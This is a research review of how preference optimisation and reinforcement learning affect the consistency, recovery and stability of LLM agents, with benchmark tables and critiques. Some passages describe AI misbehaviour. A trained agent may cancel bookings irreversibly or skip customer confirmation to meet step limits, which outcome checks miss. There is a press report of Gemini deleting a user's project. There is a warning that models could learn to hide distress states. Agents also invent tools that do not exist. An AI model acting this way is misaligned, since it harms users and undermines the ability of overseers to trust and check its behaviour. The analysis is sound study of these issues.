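In theory, preference training on whole tasks could help somewhat, because an agent's own failed runs include situations that follow a mistake, unlike the expert runs assumed in the imitation-learning bound. In these pairs, however, those situations appear only in the losing run, so the model learns what to avoid there without seeing what to do instead.

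### Comparing two actions in the same context

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) compares single actions. At each step of an expert's run, the model in training proposes four actions, and the software discards any that are malformed or equivalent to the expert's. It then pairs the expert's action, as the better response, with the most probable remaining proposal, as the worse one. Both responses follow the same context, so the normalising term cancels and the label applies to one decision. The software never has to execute the proposed actions.

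The method treats any action that differs from the expert's as wrong. If the expert looked up the booking before the customer's profile, the opposite order would count as a mistake. Training could therefore make an agent's actions more uniform without making its work more accurate.

Chen and Yuille also present the same decisions with different tool names and formats. In some examples they insert a failed call just before the expert's action, so the model practises continuing after an error. This covers a few of the situations expert runs leave out. The pairs still come only from expert runs, so the model never trains on the unfamiliar situations its own choices would lead to.

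They tested Agentic-DPO on the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, using 3,786 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 21.7% of the time after ordinary SFT, 23.8% after SFT with the same varied examples, and 41.4% after Agentic-DPO. Smaller models also did better with Agentic-DPO than with the varied SFT, rising from 22.1% to 35.2% with 2 billion parameters and from 26.5% to 38.5% with 4 billion.

These are large gains, but the comparisons between actions may not account for all of them. Agentic-DPO starts from the SFT model and trains it for up to five more rounds, while it also keeps imitating the expert. As Chen and Yuille describe it, the SFT baseline stops before those rounds. By their analysis, the preference term initially pushes the model only about a tenth as hard as the imitation term. An SFT model with the same extra training would be a fairer baseline. Chen and Yuille also don't state whether the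 runs used for training came from different tasks than the test.

ETO did badly in the same comparison. The 9-billion-parameter model had a 20.9% success rate, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three seeds. Chen and Yuille attribute this to the high variance of learning from whole runs. But ETO's standard deviation was only about 2 points for the two smaller models, so a single failed training run could explain the larger figure. These standard deviations also measure how much separately trained models differ, not how much one agent varies between runs.

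### Following each choice to its outcome

An expert's action is rarely the only good one. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare actions by their outcomes. As an agent attempts a task in a simulated environment they built, software saves the state at up to ten decisions. It then returns to each saved state, samples two alternative actions and lets the agent continue from each one to the end. If one action leads to success and another to failure, the two become a training pair.

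This can take 21 complete runs for one task. The labels are also uncertain, because each action gets only one continuation. If two actions are equally good and each leads to success 70% of the time, one will succeed and the other fail in 42% of cases, and the model will learn an arbitrary preference from the resulting pair. Yuan and colleagues run the continuations at temperature zero, which removes sampling randomness but still tests only one path. Running several continuations per action would give an estimated success rate for each action, and pairs built from those rates would train more directly for steadiness.

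Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on 30,395 successful runs, then applied DPO with 1,150 pairs. They tested the resulting model on *τ²-bench* (a successor to *τ-bench*), the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and MCP-Atlas, a test with a wide range of real tools. The table includes Agentic-DPO for comparison.

| Method | Test | Untrained model | After SFT | After preference training |
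|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-DPO | *τ-bench* retail | 16.5% | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| Davinci-Tool | *τ²-bench* | 52.4% | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| Davinci-Tool | Berkeley, multi-turn | 30.4% | 60.6% | 62.8% |
| Davinci-Tool | MCP-Atlas | 16.9% | 52.8% | 56.2% |

SFT produced most of Davinci-Tool's improvement. The further gain from DPO amounted to 3 of 89 tasks on MCP-Atlas, 17 of 800 on the Berkeley test and 7 of 114 on the retail part of *τ²-bench*, with no change on the telecom part. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an unchanged agent's score typically varied by 1.5 points on 500 tasks, and scores on smaller tests vary more. Any one of these gains could therefore be noise, but the rise in all three scores makes a real improvement more likely. After DPO, success rose from 47% to 55% on Berkeley requests that leave out a necessary detail, but fell from 63% to 61.5% on those where a necessary tool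 is missing.

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for saved states. The study used the same DPO loss with two kinds of pairs. The first kind came from separate runs of the same task, and 79.3% of these comparisons fell in the first fifth of the run. For the second kind, a larger model tried alternative actions from saved states spread along successful runs, so 56.4% of the comparisons fell at or after the midpoint. Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks, and BabaIsAI, a set of puzzles whose rules the agent can change.

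| Training | Success on BabyAI | Success on BabaIsAI |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82% | 90% |
| DPO, pairs from separate runs | 76% | 78% |
| DPO, pairs from saved states | 84% | 94% |

DPO produced a worse agent than SFT alone when the preference pairs came from separate runs, but a better one when they came from saved states. The choice of pairs evidently matters a great deal, even when the loss is the same.

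### What the averages leave out

Neither Chen and Yuille nor Yuan and colleagues report pass^k or the spread between repeated runs of one agent. Their results show higher average success, but not whether success is steadier.

This gap matters because an agent's pass^4 could fall even as its average success rate rises from 23.8% to 41.4%. If the earlier agent always succeeded on the same 23.8% of tasks, its pass^4 would be 23.8%. If the later agent had a 41.4% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 would be 2.9%. This example is extreme, but outcomes can vary more when the success rate is closer to one half.

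Yuan and colleagues compare the outcomes of individual tasks before and after SFT, using one run of each model. Of 1,116 tasks, 441 went from failure to success and 78 went from success to failure, about a fifth of the tasks the model had solved before SFT. SFT may have damaged some of the model's skills, or these may be tasks that both models solve only some of the time. Repeated runs would distinguish these explanations.

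### Keeping several ways to succeed

Ko and colleagues want an agent to keep several successful strategies, so that it has an alternative if one is blocked. Ordinary DPO favours successes over failures but sets no target for how to divide probability among the successes. Their method, Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO), adds one. For the successful actions from a saved state, it aims for

$$q(j) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

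where $y_j$ is one of those actions and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. An exponent below 1 evens out the probabilities, the opposite of sharpening. Suppose the reference model splits its probability 80 to 20 between two successful actions. DDO's target is 67 to 33, which lowers the chance that two runs make the same choice from 68% to 56%. Comparisons between a success and a failure work as in DPO.

Ko and colleagues ran each task repeatedly and grouped the successful runs into distinct strategies. They averaged the results over BabyAI, BabaIsAI and WebShop.

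| Training | Success | Distinct successful strategies per run |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

DPO narrowed the agent's behaviour for little benefit. On WebShop, the number of strategies per run fell from 0.17 to 0.12, while success stayed at 26%. DDO appears to preserve variety more than increase it. The number of strategies per success is about 0.55 for SFT, 0.46 for DPO and 0.53 for DDO, so DDO's higher number of strategies per run comes from succeeding more often.

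The main results don't include pass^k, but DDO succeeded 99% of the time on BabaIsAI, so its pass^5 there must be about 0.95 or higher. It also used 0.47 distinct strategies per run, so an agent can have very steady outcomes while varying its strategy.

To test recovery, Ko and colleagues took successful BabyAI runs, replaced one action with a different valid one and let the agent continue. The DDO agent still succeeded in 75.2% of cases and the DPO agent in 69.7%. Variety may have helped, but the DDO agent was also better at BabyAI in general (92% success compared with 84%), which could explain the difference by itself.

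Sampling settings can restore much of the variety that DPO removes. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 increased the DPO agent's strategies per run from 0.31 to 0.39, and success fell by only one percentage point. At temperature zero, which a developer might choose for repeatability, success dropped by eight points to 60%.

### Acting alike when tools have new names

Some variation in an agent's behaviour has no benefit, such as acting differently because a provider renamed a tool. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) train agents to ignore such changes. They add a consistency penalty to reinforcement learning or supervised training, and do not use preference optimisation.

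They first replace tool names with neutral labels such as `function_01`. They then make a second version of each training example that relabels and reorders the tools and adds an inferior copy of each. The penalty is the KL divergence between the agent's choices in the two versions, with each tool matched to its counterpart. When choosing between two tools, an agent that picks the right one with probability 0.9 in the first version and 0.6 in the second gets a penalty of 0.31. An agent that is equally wrong in both gets no penalty, so it still has to learn which tool is right from the ordinary reward.

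In the main test, Tajdini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning and measured its accuracy on single-turn requests. Some requests were altered to include typos, misleading tools, or a cheaper or faster equivalent of the right tool. None of these alterations appeared in training.

| Set-up | Original requests | Altered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original names | 73.3% | 40.6% |
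| Ordinary training, neutral names in the test | 70.7% | 49.5% |
| Training on both versions of each example | 74.0% | 54.2% |
| The same, with the consistency penalty | 74.9% | 56.1% |

Neutral names and more varied examples account for most of the improvement. The penalty adds 1.9 points for this model and 1.0 for Qwen3.5-4B. Each result comes from a single training run and has a margin of error of up to 2 points, so the penalty's benefit is uncertain. The test measures accuracy, not whether the agent makes the same choice on the same request before and after a change.

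Renaming an agent's actions can sharply reduce its reward, though. AgentLM-7B, a model trained on agent runs, had an average reward of 78.9 on WebShop. When the actions `search` and `click` became `find` and `press`, its reward fell to 5.5. Consistency training raised it to 76.0 under the new names. But the original model scored 75.7 when software translated the action names into neutral labels, so a change to the harness would have recovered nearly all of the lost reward without extra training. Swapping the two names, so that each described the other action, reduced both models' rewards to zero.

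The evidence for longer tasks is weaker. On *τ²-bench*, the agent trained for consistency lost less reward when the tools or requests changed, but the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still received more reward in every condition.

DDO and consistency training are compatible, because DDO preserves variety within one context while consistency training removes differences in behaviour between equivalent contexts. For example, an agent could split its runs 60 to 40 between two good strategies, and keep that split when its tools are renamed. Keeping several strategies makes sense for web research, where a page may be down and any sound method is acceptable. It makes less sense for an airline whose policy fixes the order of the steps, or whose auditors need to know the steps in advance. Training an agent to ignore names is useful when its tools come from many providers, but the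 developer has to know which changes are harmless. The agent should choose differently, for instance, if a new description marks a tool as deprecated.

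## Does reinforcement learning on task outcomes make agents steadier?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning can make an agent succeed much more consistently, mainly on tasks it already solved some of the time. Part of the gain comes from recovering after mistakes rather than making fewer of them. The benefit therefore shrinks when the agent is allowed few steps or can't undo a mistake.

### Learning from mixed results

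Most of the experiments in this area use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. Training makes the choices in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. If six of eight attempts succeed, each success scores +0.58 and each failure −1.73. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

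An agent trained with GRPO learns only from tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, which are the ones that make its outcomes unpredictable. It learns nothing from a task it keeps failing, unless an attempt eventually succeeds by luck.

Xu and Wang (2026) show in *Learning to Use Tools* how this can affect consistency. They trained a model to solve Countdown puzzles, where the goal is to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and let it check its arithmetic with a calculator. After SFT, they applied several kinds of outcome-based reinforcement learning. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose attempts all had the same result (60.7% of groups in this experiment). The table gives results on 1,024 new puzzles.

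| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | Two attempts end differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.8% | 73.7% | 26% |
| SFT, then RLOO | 56.6% | 74.0% | 12% |
| SFT, then DAPO | 66.0% | 76.6% | 8% |

The last column follows from the paper's published scores but doesn't appear in the paper itself. The chance that exactly one of two attempts succeeds is 2(pass@2 − pass@1), and pass@2 was 48.9%, 62.8% and 70.1% for the three models. On the Princeton score, outcome consistency rose from about 0.48 after SFT to 0.84 after DAPO.

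Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain this. If the model had been equally likely to solve every puzzle, two attempts would have ended differently 46% of the time after SFT and 45% after DAPO. DAPO training turned many puzzles the model sometimes solved into ones it nearly always solved, but the share it never solved in 16 attempts fell only from 26.3% to 23.4%. These are short tasks, though, with about one calculator call per attempt.

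### More reliable, or more capable?

The Countdown results fit the sceptical view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Xu and Wang trace this view to a 2025 study of single-turn reasoning by Yue and colleagues. In that study, trained models beat their base models on pass@1, but the base models caught up with them, and sometimes overtook them, as the number of attempts grew.

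An invented example shows how the two curves can cross. An untrained model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 5%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| pass@4 | 47% | 50% |
| pass@64 | 98% | 50% |
| pass^4 | 0.4% | 33% |

The untrained model overtakes the trained one at five attempts because it still occasionally solves the second problem. But the trained model is far more likely to succeed four times in a row. If the sceptical view is right, reinforcement learning doesn't teach agents new skills, but it does make them more predictable.

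*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) argues that tool use is different. The paper measures PASS@(*k*,*T*), the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds when each run is limited to *T* rounds of tool use. The limit on rounds matters because some tasks need several. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, an agent has to look up the director before searching for their nationality. If it doesn't already know the answer, extra attempts with one search each won't help much.

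Zhai and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions from HotPotQA, whose answers draw on two documents. They trained one copy with GRPO and the other with SFT on one expert run per question. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 new "bridge" questions, where the second search depends on the first, with up to five searches per attempt.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Distinct search sequences in 64 runs |
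|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.3% | 77% | 40.1 |
| SFT | 27.4% | 73% | 14.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81% | 45.5 |

Here, reinforcement learning widened the range of questions the agent could solve, while SFT narrowed it. But on questions that each model solved at least once, the success rate per attempt fell from 47% to 41% after reinforcement learning, whereas it rose on Countdown. The SFT agent searched most uniformly and had the lowest success rate.

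The evidence that reinforcement learning lets the agent solve questions the untrained model can't is weak. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved five bridge questions that the untrained one didn't, and failed one that the untrained agent solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A copy saved 150 training steps earlier solved 78 questions, only one more than the untrained model. A model that solves a question in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of never solving it in 64 attempts, so the untrained model may have been able to solve some of the "new" questions. The evidence for an advantage over SFT is stronger, since the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the SFT agent didn't and failed one that the SFT agent solved.

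Zhai and colleagues also define capability too loosely. They count a question as within a model's capability if the model has any chance of solving it with unlimited attempts. But a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so by this definition it can solve everything. In practice, the test measures whether a successful strategy is common enough to appear in 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues think that reinforcement learning shifted probability among strategies the base model already had, which a sceptic could accept. Much of the dispute is about how rare a strategy must be in the base model before making it usable counts as a new ability.

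### Is imitation or the examples to blame?

Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference between their two agents to the learning signal, because both trained on the same 200 questions. But the amount of training also differed greatly. The GRPO agent generated about 16,000 attempts over 55 hours of training, while the SFT agent trained for about 12 minutes on 200 runs built from a template.

Better examples can greatly improve the results of SFT. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. They compared synthetic examples, in which tool calls replace parts of an existing solution, with complete runs by an agent that really used the tool. On the 2025 AIME problems, average success was 3.7% with the synthetic examples and 29.8% with the complete runs, and pass@32 was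 22% with the synthetic examples and 73% with the complete runs. The narrowing that Zhai and colleagues found may therefore come from their examples rather than from imitation in general.

Results also depend on how the reinforcement learning is done. Yu, Yang and colleagues found that one version of GRPO raised both average success and pass@32 by more than 10 points, while a more conservative version raised average success but lowered pass@32. They attribute this to tight limits on how far the conservative version could move from its starting point. However, only the first version's reward penalised overlong answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

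### Better recovery without better steps

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, provide broader evidence that training can extend an agent's reach. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four tasks:

- FrozenLake, the grid-crossing puzzle.
- DeepCoder-MT, in which the agent submits a program, sees which tests it fails and revises it.
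- Tool use from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.
- InterCode-SQL, which involves writing database queries.

With generous step limits, the trained models stayed ahead of the untrained ones as the number of attempts rose to 128.

One possible explanation is that the trained agents make better choices at each step. To check, Zhu and colleagues collected partly finished runs, half from the trained 4B model and half from the untrained one. At each stopping point, they sampled 16 next actions from each model and compared their average quality. They measured quality in FrozenLake by calculating exactly how good each move was, and in DeepCoder-MT by the share of tests that the next program passed.

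They then repeated the comparison just after an error. In FrozenLake, the error was a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose better, ordinary states | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model chose better, after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Untrained model's final success after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
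| Trained model's final success after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

At ordinary points in a run, the trained model's choices were no better than the untrained model's, and on average slightly worse. The trained model did better after errors and late in a run. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

The inserted errors only roughly resemble the mistakes agents make themselves. A small edit that breaks a program may be easier to repair than a solution based on a misunderstanding. But Zhu and colleagues also looked at 191 tool-call errors that the models themselves made on the Berkeley tasks. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

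An agent that recovers well can succeed more often even if it makes more mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained agent makes a mistake on 10% of steps and then has a 20% chance of fixing it at each step. The trained agent makes a mistake on 12% of steps but has a 50% chance of fixing it at each step. The table gives the probability that no mistake remains at the end.

| Length of run | Untrained | Trained |
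|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 90% | 88% |
| 3 steps | 78% | 82% |
| 10 steps | 68% | 81% |
| 10 steps, no mistake can be undone | 35% | 28% |

The trained agent starts slightly behind and pulls ahead as it gets more chances to repair its mistakes. If no mistake can be undone, its better recovery doesn't help, and it does worse because it makes more mistakes. In the flight task, an agent trained in a simulator could learn to cancel the ticket first and fix any problems afterwards. That might work in the simulator, but a real airline could sell the last seat before the agent rebooks.

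The step scores may make the trained agent look more careless than it is. The FrozenLake score assumes perfect play after the current move, so a short path beside a hole scores higher than a longer, safer one. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes may be right to take the longer path. In DeepCoder-MT, a rough first program scores badly even if its failed tests show what to fix. Both choices make sense when the agent can take more steps, but not when its first action is final.

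Zhu and colleagues also compared how likely the two models were to produce the same runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The trained model gave its own successful runs far more probability than the untrained model did, which is expected because a model generally gives its own output more probability than another model does. But the trained model also gave the untrained model's successful runs more probability than the untrained model itself did. By the end of these runs, the average difference was 26 on a natural logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 200 billion. Training had therefore made existing successes more likely, as expected on the sceptical view, even though it also extended what the agent could do.

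### When steps run short

If recovery is the trained agent's main strength, a tight step limit should remove its advantage. Zhu and colleagues tested this by telling each agent its limit and how many steps it had left. The table gives their pass@8 scores for the 4B model at a quarter of the full limit and at the full limit.

| Task | Untrained, quarter | GRPO, quarter | Untrained, full | GRPO, full |
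|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Berkeley tool use | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

The trained model was ahead on every task at the full limit but on none at a quarter of it. The 8B model showed the same pattern, with the largest reversal on DeepCoder-MT, where the trained version scored 31.5% and the untrained one 42.8%.

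Some tasks become impossible with so few steps, but this can't explain the result on programming and database queries, which a good enough agent could always solve in one step. A more plausible explanation is that GRPO always trained the model with the full step limit, so it had no practice at working quickly. It may have learned to submit a rough attempt and rely on feedback to improve it.

Allowing more steps can also make an untrained agent less reliable. Zhai and colleagues tested comparison questions, which need two independent searches. The untrained model's pass@1 fell from 31.6% with a limit of two searches to 18.6% with a limit of five, contrary to the paper's claim that PASS@(*k*,*T*) can never fall as the limit *T* rises. The agent trained with reinforcement learning dropped only from 29.9% to 27.8%, and it beat the untrained agent at every limit tested except two searches.

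### Training with different limits

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy called BudgetMix, which varies the step limit during training. For each task, the software randomly picks a limit between 10% and 100% of the full one, in increments of 10 percentage points, and tells the model what it is. All attempts in a group share a limit, and an attempt that runs out of steps gets no reward. The model therefore has to do well both with and without enough steps to repair mistakes.

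Zhu and colleagues combined BudgetMix with GRPO and two other reinforcement learning algorithms, on both model sizes and all four tasks. Compared with training at the full limit, BudgetMix raised pass@8 by an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the limit, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three quarters and 1.3 at the full limit. They don't give error ranges, but BudgetMix was ahead in all 24 comparisons at a quarter of the limit, which would be very unlikely by chance.

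After BudgetMix training, the 4B model also chose better actions than the untrained model at ordinary points in a run, so reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make individual steps worse.

Rewarding good steps directly had mixed results. GiGPO, one of the other two algorithms, compares actions that different runs took from the same state. At a quarter of the limit on FrozenLake, it raised the 4B model's score from 30.3% to 38.4%. On DeepCoder-MT, where two runs rarely reach the same state, the score fell from 34.0% to 28.8%. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol grade each action, but its grades didn't help consistently across tasks.

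BudgetMix still rewards only success within the limit. An airline agent under a tight limit could save a step by not asking the customer to confirm a cancellation, and a check of the final database wouldn't detect this. If some actions can't be undone, the reward needs to penalise the agent for taking them without permission, as well as for exceeding the limit. The BudgetMix results also use pass@8, so they show that an agent under a tight limit is more likely to succeed at least once in eight runs. They don't show that it is more likely to succeed in all eight.

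### Succeeding every time

In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report pass^3 alongside pass@3, which gives a more direct view of steadiness. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on everyday office tasks such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets, first with SFT and then with GRPO. They tested it on ClawEval, a benchmark of similar tasks.

| Training | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass@3 | Tasks with mixed results |
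|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 14.3% | 39.8% | 25.5% |
| SFT | 36.2% | 21.7% | 52.1% | 30.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 31.7% | 55.9% | 24.2% |

The last column, pass@3 minus pass^3, is the share of tasks with mixed results. SFT increased both this share and the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in three attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised pass^3 by 10 points and pass@3 by about 4, so it mainly made success more repeatable. Over both stages, pass^3 more than doubled, but the share of tasks with mixed results, where the agent's outcome is unpredictable, fell only slightly.

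The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the harness. In a lightweight harness called ZeroClaw, pass@1 rose from 44.5% to 48.5%, while pass@3 barely moved, from 66.5% to 67.1%. In OpenAI's more complex Codex harness, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 32.5% and pass@3 from 35.4% to 51.5%. The same trained model became slightly more consistent in ZeroClaw, but in Codex it solved many more tasks within three attempts. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning always improves only consistency, or always expands the range of tasks an agent can solve.

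Yu, Peng and colleagues also compared 100 runs from before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the agent in Codex checked its own changes more often, used more of the tools each task needed and recovered from more failed commands. Recovery remained its weakest skill, which is consistent with the many uncorrected tool errors that Zhu and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the training software discards any run that ends in a crash, a network fault or a time-out, so the agent learns nothing from those runs. Discarding them avoids punishing the agent for faults it didn't cause.

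### The same reward, different habits

Checking only the outcome of a task leaves the agent free to choose how it does the work. In ZeroClaw, reinforcement learning reduced general-purpose shell commands from 22.6% to 13.9% of the agent's tool calls and shifted the agent towards tools designed for the job. Yu, Yang and colleagues saw a less welcome change when they trained a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before answering. On mathematics problems, it gradually stopped using the code interpreter altogether, even though the reward included a small bonus for tool calls.

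SFT on complete tool-using runs beforehand prevented this. The reasoning model kept using its tools and ended up about as accurate as an ordinary instruction-tuned model with the same training. However, the reasoning model also had to cut back its long deliberation as it learned, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed. Similarly, an airline agent that stopped looking up fares might keep passing its tests until the fares changed. Developers who need predictable behaviour should therefore compare both tool use and task success before and after training.

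### Fair comparisons with preference optimisation

None of these experiments includes an agent trained with preference optimisation, so the two methods can only be compared across papers, which is risky. OpenForge RL and Davinci-Tool both report results on 89 tasks from MCP-Atlas. After SFT, reinforcement learning raised the number of solved tasks from 21 to 25 in OpenForge RL, and DPO raised it from 47 to 50 in Davinci-Tool. But the agents started from different models, and Davinci-Tool used about 34 times as many examples for SFT. Results also varied between the papers for the same model, as Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct without further training solved 17 tasks in one and 15 in the other. The one-task difference between the gains is therefore not evidence that either method works better.

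Comparisons within one experiment are more useful. In the DeLoop experiment, training on preference pairs left fewer loops than reinforcement learning with a loop penalty. Both methods used the same model, tasks and summarised history, so this is a fairly good comparison for repeated calls. It doesn't settle which method makes success more repeatable, since neither changed the success rate much and the comparison didn't include pass^k.

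A fair test of steadiness would train DPO and GRPO from the same SFT model, with the same tasks, success check and number of attempts. DPO would learn from pairs of successful and failed attempts, and GRPO from the reward for each attempt. Because GRPO keeps generating new attempts during training, DPO would also need fresh pairs from its current model. Otherwise, any advantage GRPO showed in recovering from errors could come from the fresh attempts rather than from the reward.

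## Can post-training make an agent less stable?

Post-training can make a model less stable even while its test scores rise. Whether it does depends largely on which situations the training covers. If every training task has a solution, for example, the model gets no practice at saying that it can't do something.

### Distress under repeated rejection

Google's Gemma models tend to give frustrated responses when a user keeps telling them they are wrong. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested nine models on unsolvable number puzzles, simple questions and ordinary user requests. They rejected every answer, up to seven times in a row, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. In the longest conversations, more than 70% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's results scored 5 or above. Gemini models also showed raised frustration,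 but for every model from other companies, fewer than 1% of results scored that high.

The high-scoring responses ranged from abject apologies to incoherent text in capitals and rows of emojis. The ratings measure wording, and Soligo and colleagues leave open whether anything inside the model corresponds to it. Either way, the model's responses break down after failure, which is one of the things people mean by erratic behaviour.

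In one control experiment, the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue". Frustration stayed flat, so the impossible puzzle alone did not increase it. In another, they kept the rejections but hid the model's earlier responses. About 14% of responses to the puzzles then scored 5 or above by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the earlier responses were visible. Gemma's earlier frustrated responses made later ones more likely, much like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with arithmetic errors.

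To find out where the tendency came from, the researchers compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Base models don't reliably take part in conversations, so each model continued the openings of 20 frustrated Gemma responses, which Claude had paraphrased. Some puzzle openings stopped after 20 tokens, before any emotional language. Gemma's base model continued these with high frustration 2% of the time, and its instruction-tuned version did so 6% of the time. The instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo models never did.

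The three base models behaved similarly on the puzzles. On other questions, OLMo's base model showed high frustration most often, at 14%, compared with 8% for Gemma's and 5% for Qwen's. Instruction training then reduced distress in OLMo and Qwen but increased it in Gemma.

The difference between 2% and 6% comes from ten puzzle openings, all from Gemma, so its size is uncertain. Soligo and colleagues had no access to Gemma's intermediate checkpoints, so they could trace the divergence to post-training but not to a particular stage. The result is therefore not evidence that preference optimisation caused the distress.

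### Why preference pairs worked and imitation did not

Preference optimisation was an effective remedy. The researchers first got calmer responses from Gemma by adding reassuring messages to the conversation. Even then, 10.5% of responses scored 5 or above, so they kept only conversations in which every response scored 0 or 1, and removed the reassuring messages. They then paired 280 of these calm responses with frustrated responses to the same questions at the same turn.

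One pass of DPO over the pairs cut the average share of high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%. The training data contained only number puzzles, in conversations of at most three turns, but the improvement carried over to other questions, hostile users and eight-turn conversations. Scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests did not fall.

The pairs didn't need to show the worst behaviour. About two thirds of the frustrated responses scored 3, and 17 of the 280 scored 6 or more. A plausible reason is that the worst outbursts grow out of milder ones, so preventing the milder ones also prevents the worst.

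SFT on 650 calm responses, mixed with 500 ordinary examples, did not reduce Gemma's frustration. A second dataset, in which the responses imitated an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased it. Soligo and colleagues point out that SFT made Gemma wordier, which left more room for emotional language. On puzzles with hostile or disappointed users, its average response grew from 447 words to 836 with the first dataset and 1,074 with the second. After DPO, the average was 433 words.

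The examples suggest another reason. In one response that the judge rated 0, the model writes that it feels terrible and is sincerely sorry. SFT trains a model to imitate the apologies along with the calm. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so apologies that appear in both have less influence. However, the two methods also used different amounts of data and different learning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

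### Calm is not recovery

DPO prevented most breakdowns but didn't teach Gemma to recover from one. The researchers took extremely frustrated responses, cut off the last 200 tokens and asked each model to continue. In 38% of cases, the DPO model's continuation still scored 5 or above, which was better than the original instruction-tuned model and about the same as the base model.

This may be because the calm response in each pair is calm from its first word, so the training data has no examples of continuing well from the middle of an outburst. Preference training on whole runs also lacks these examples. Pairs that begin partway through a breakdown would provide them.

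The training might also hide distress without removing its cause. Soligo and colleagues found that changing only the model's late layers barely reduced the frustrated language, while changing a few middle layers worked nearly as well as changing all of them. They also measured less negative emotion in the model's internal activity after DPO. They warn that a more capable model might learn to hide such states.

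All of these experiments were conversations without tools or actions. Press reports describe Gemini deleting a user's project after a similar outburst, but the study didn't test whether distress makes an agent act differently. It is also unclear whether a tool's error message has the same effect as a user's rejection. The judge scored only tone, and the main training puzzles had no solution, so an agent trained this way could keep a calm tone while repeating the same failed call.

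### Inventing tools that do not exist

Reinforcement learning can make an agent more likely to act when it should decline. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, wrote requests that each need one particular tool, covering 296 tools in all. In one test the agent has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The agent should say that the necessary tool is missing. A language model judges the responses and counts inventing a tool or misusing the irrelevant one as a failure.

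Yin and colleagues used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks, only one of which had to write out its reasoning before acting. They then tried two remedies on the reasoning version.

| Version | Failures, no tool | Failures, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
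| GRPO with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

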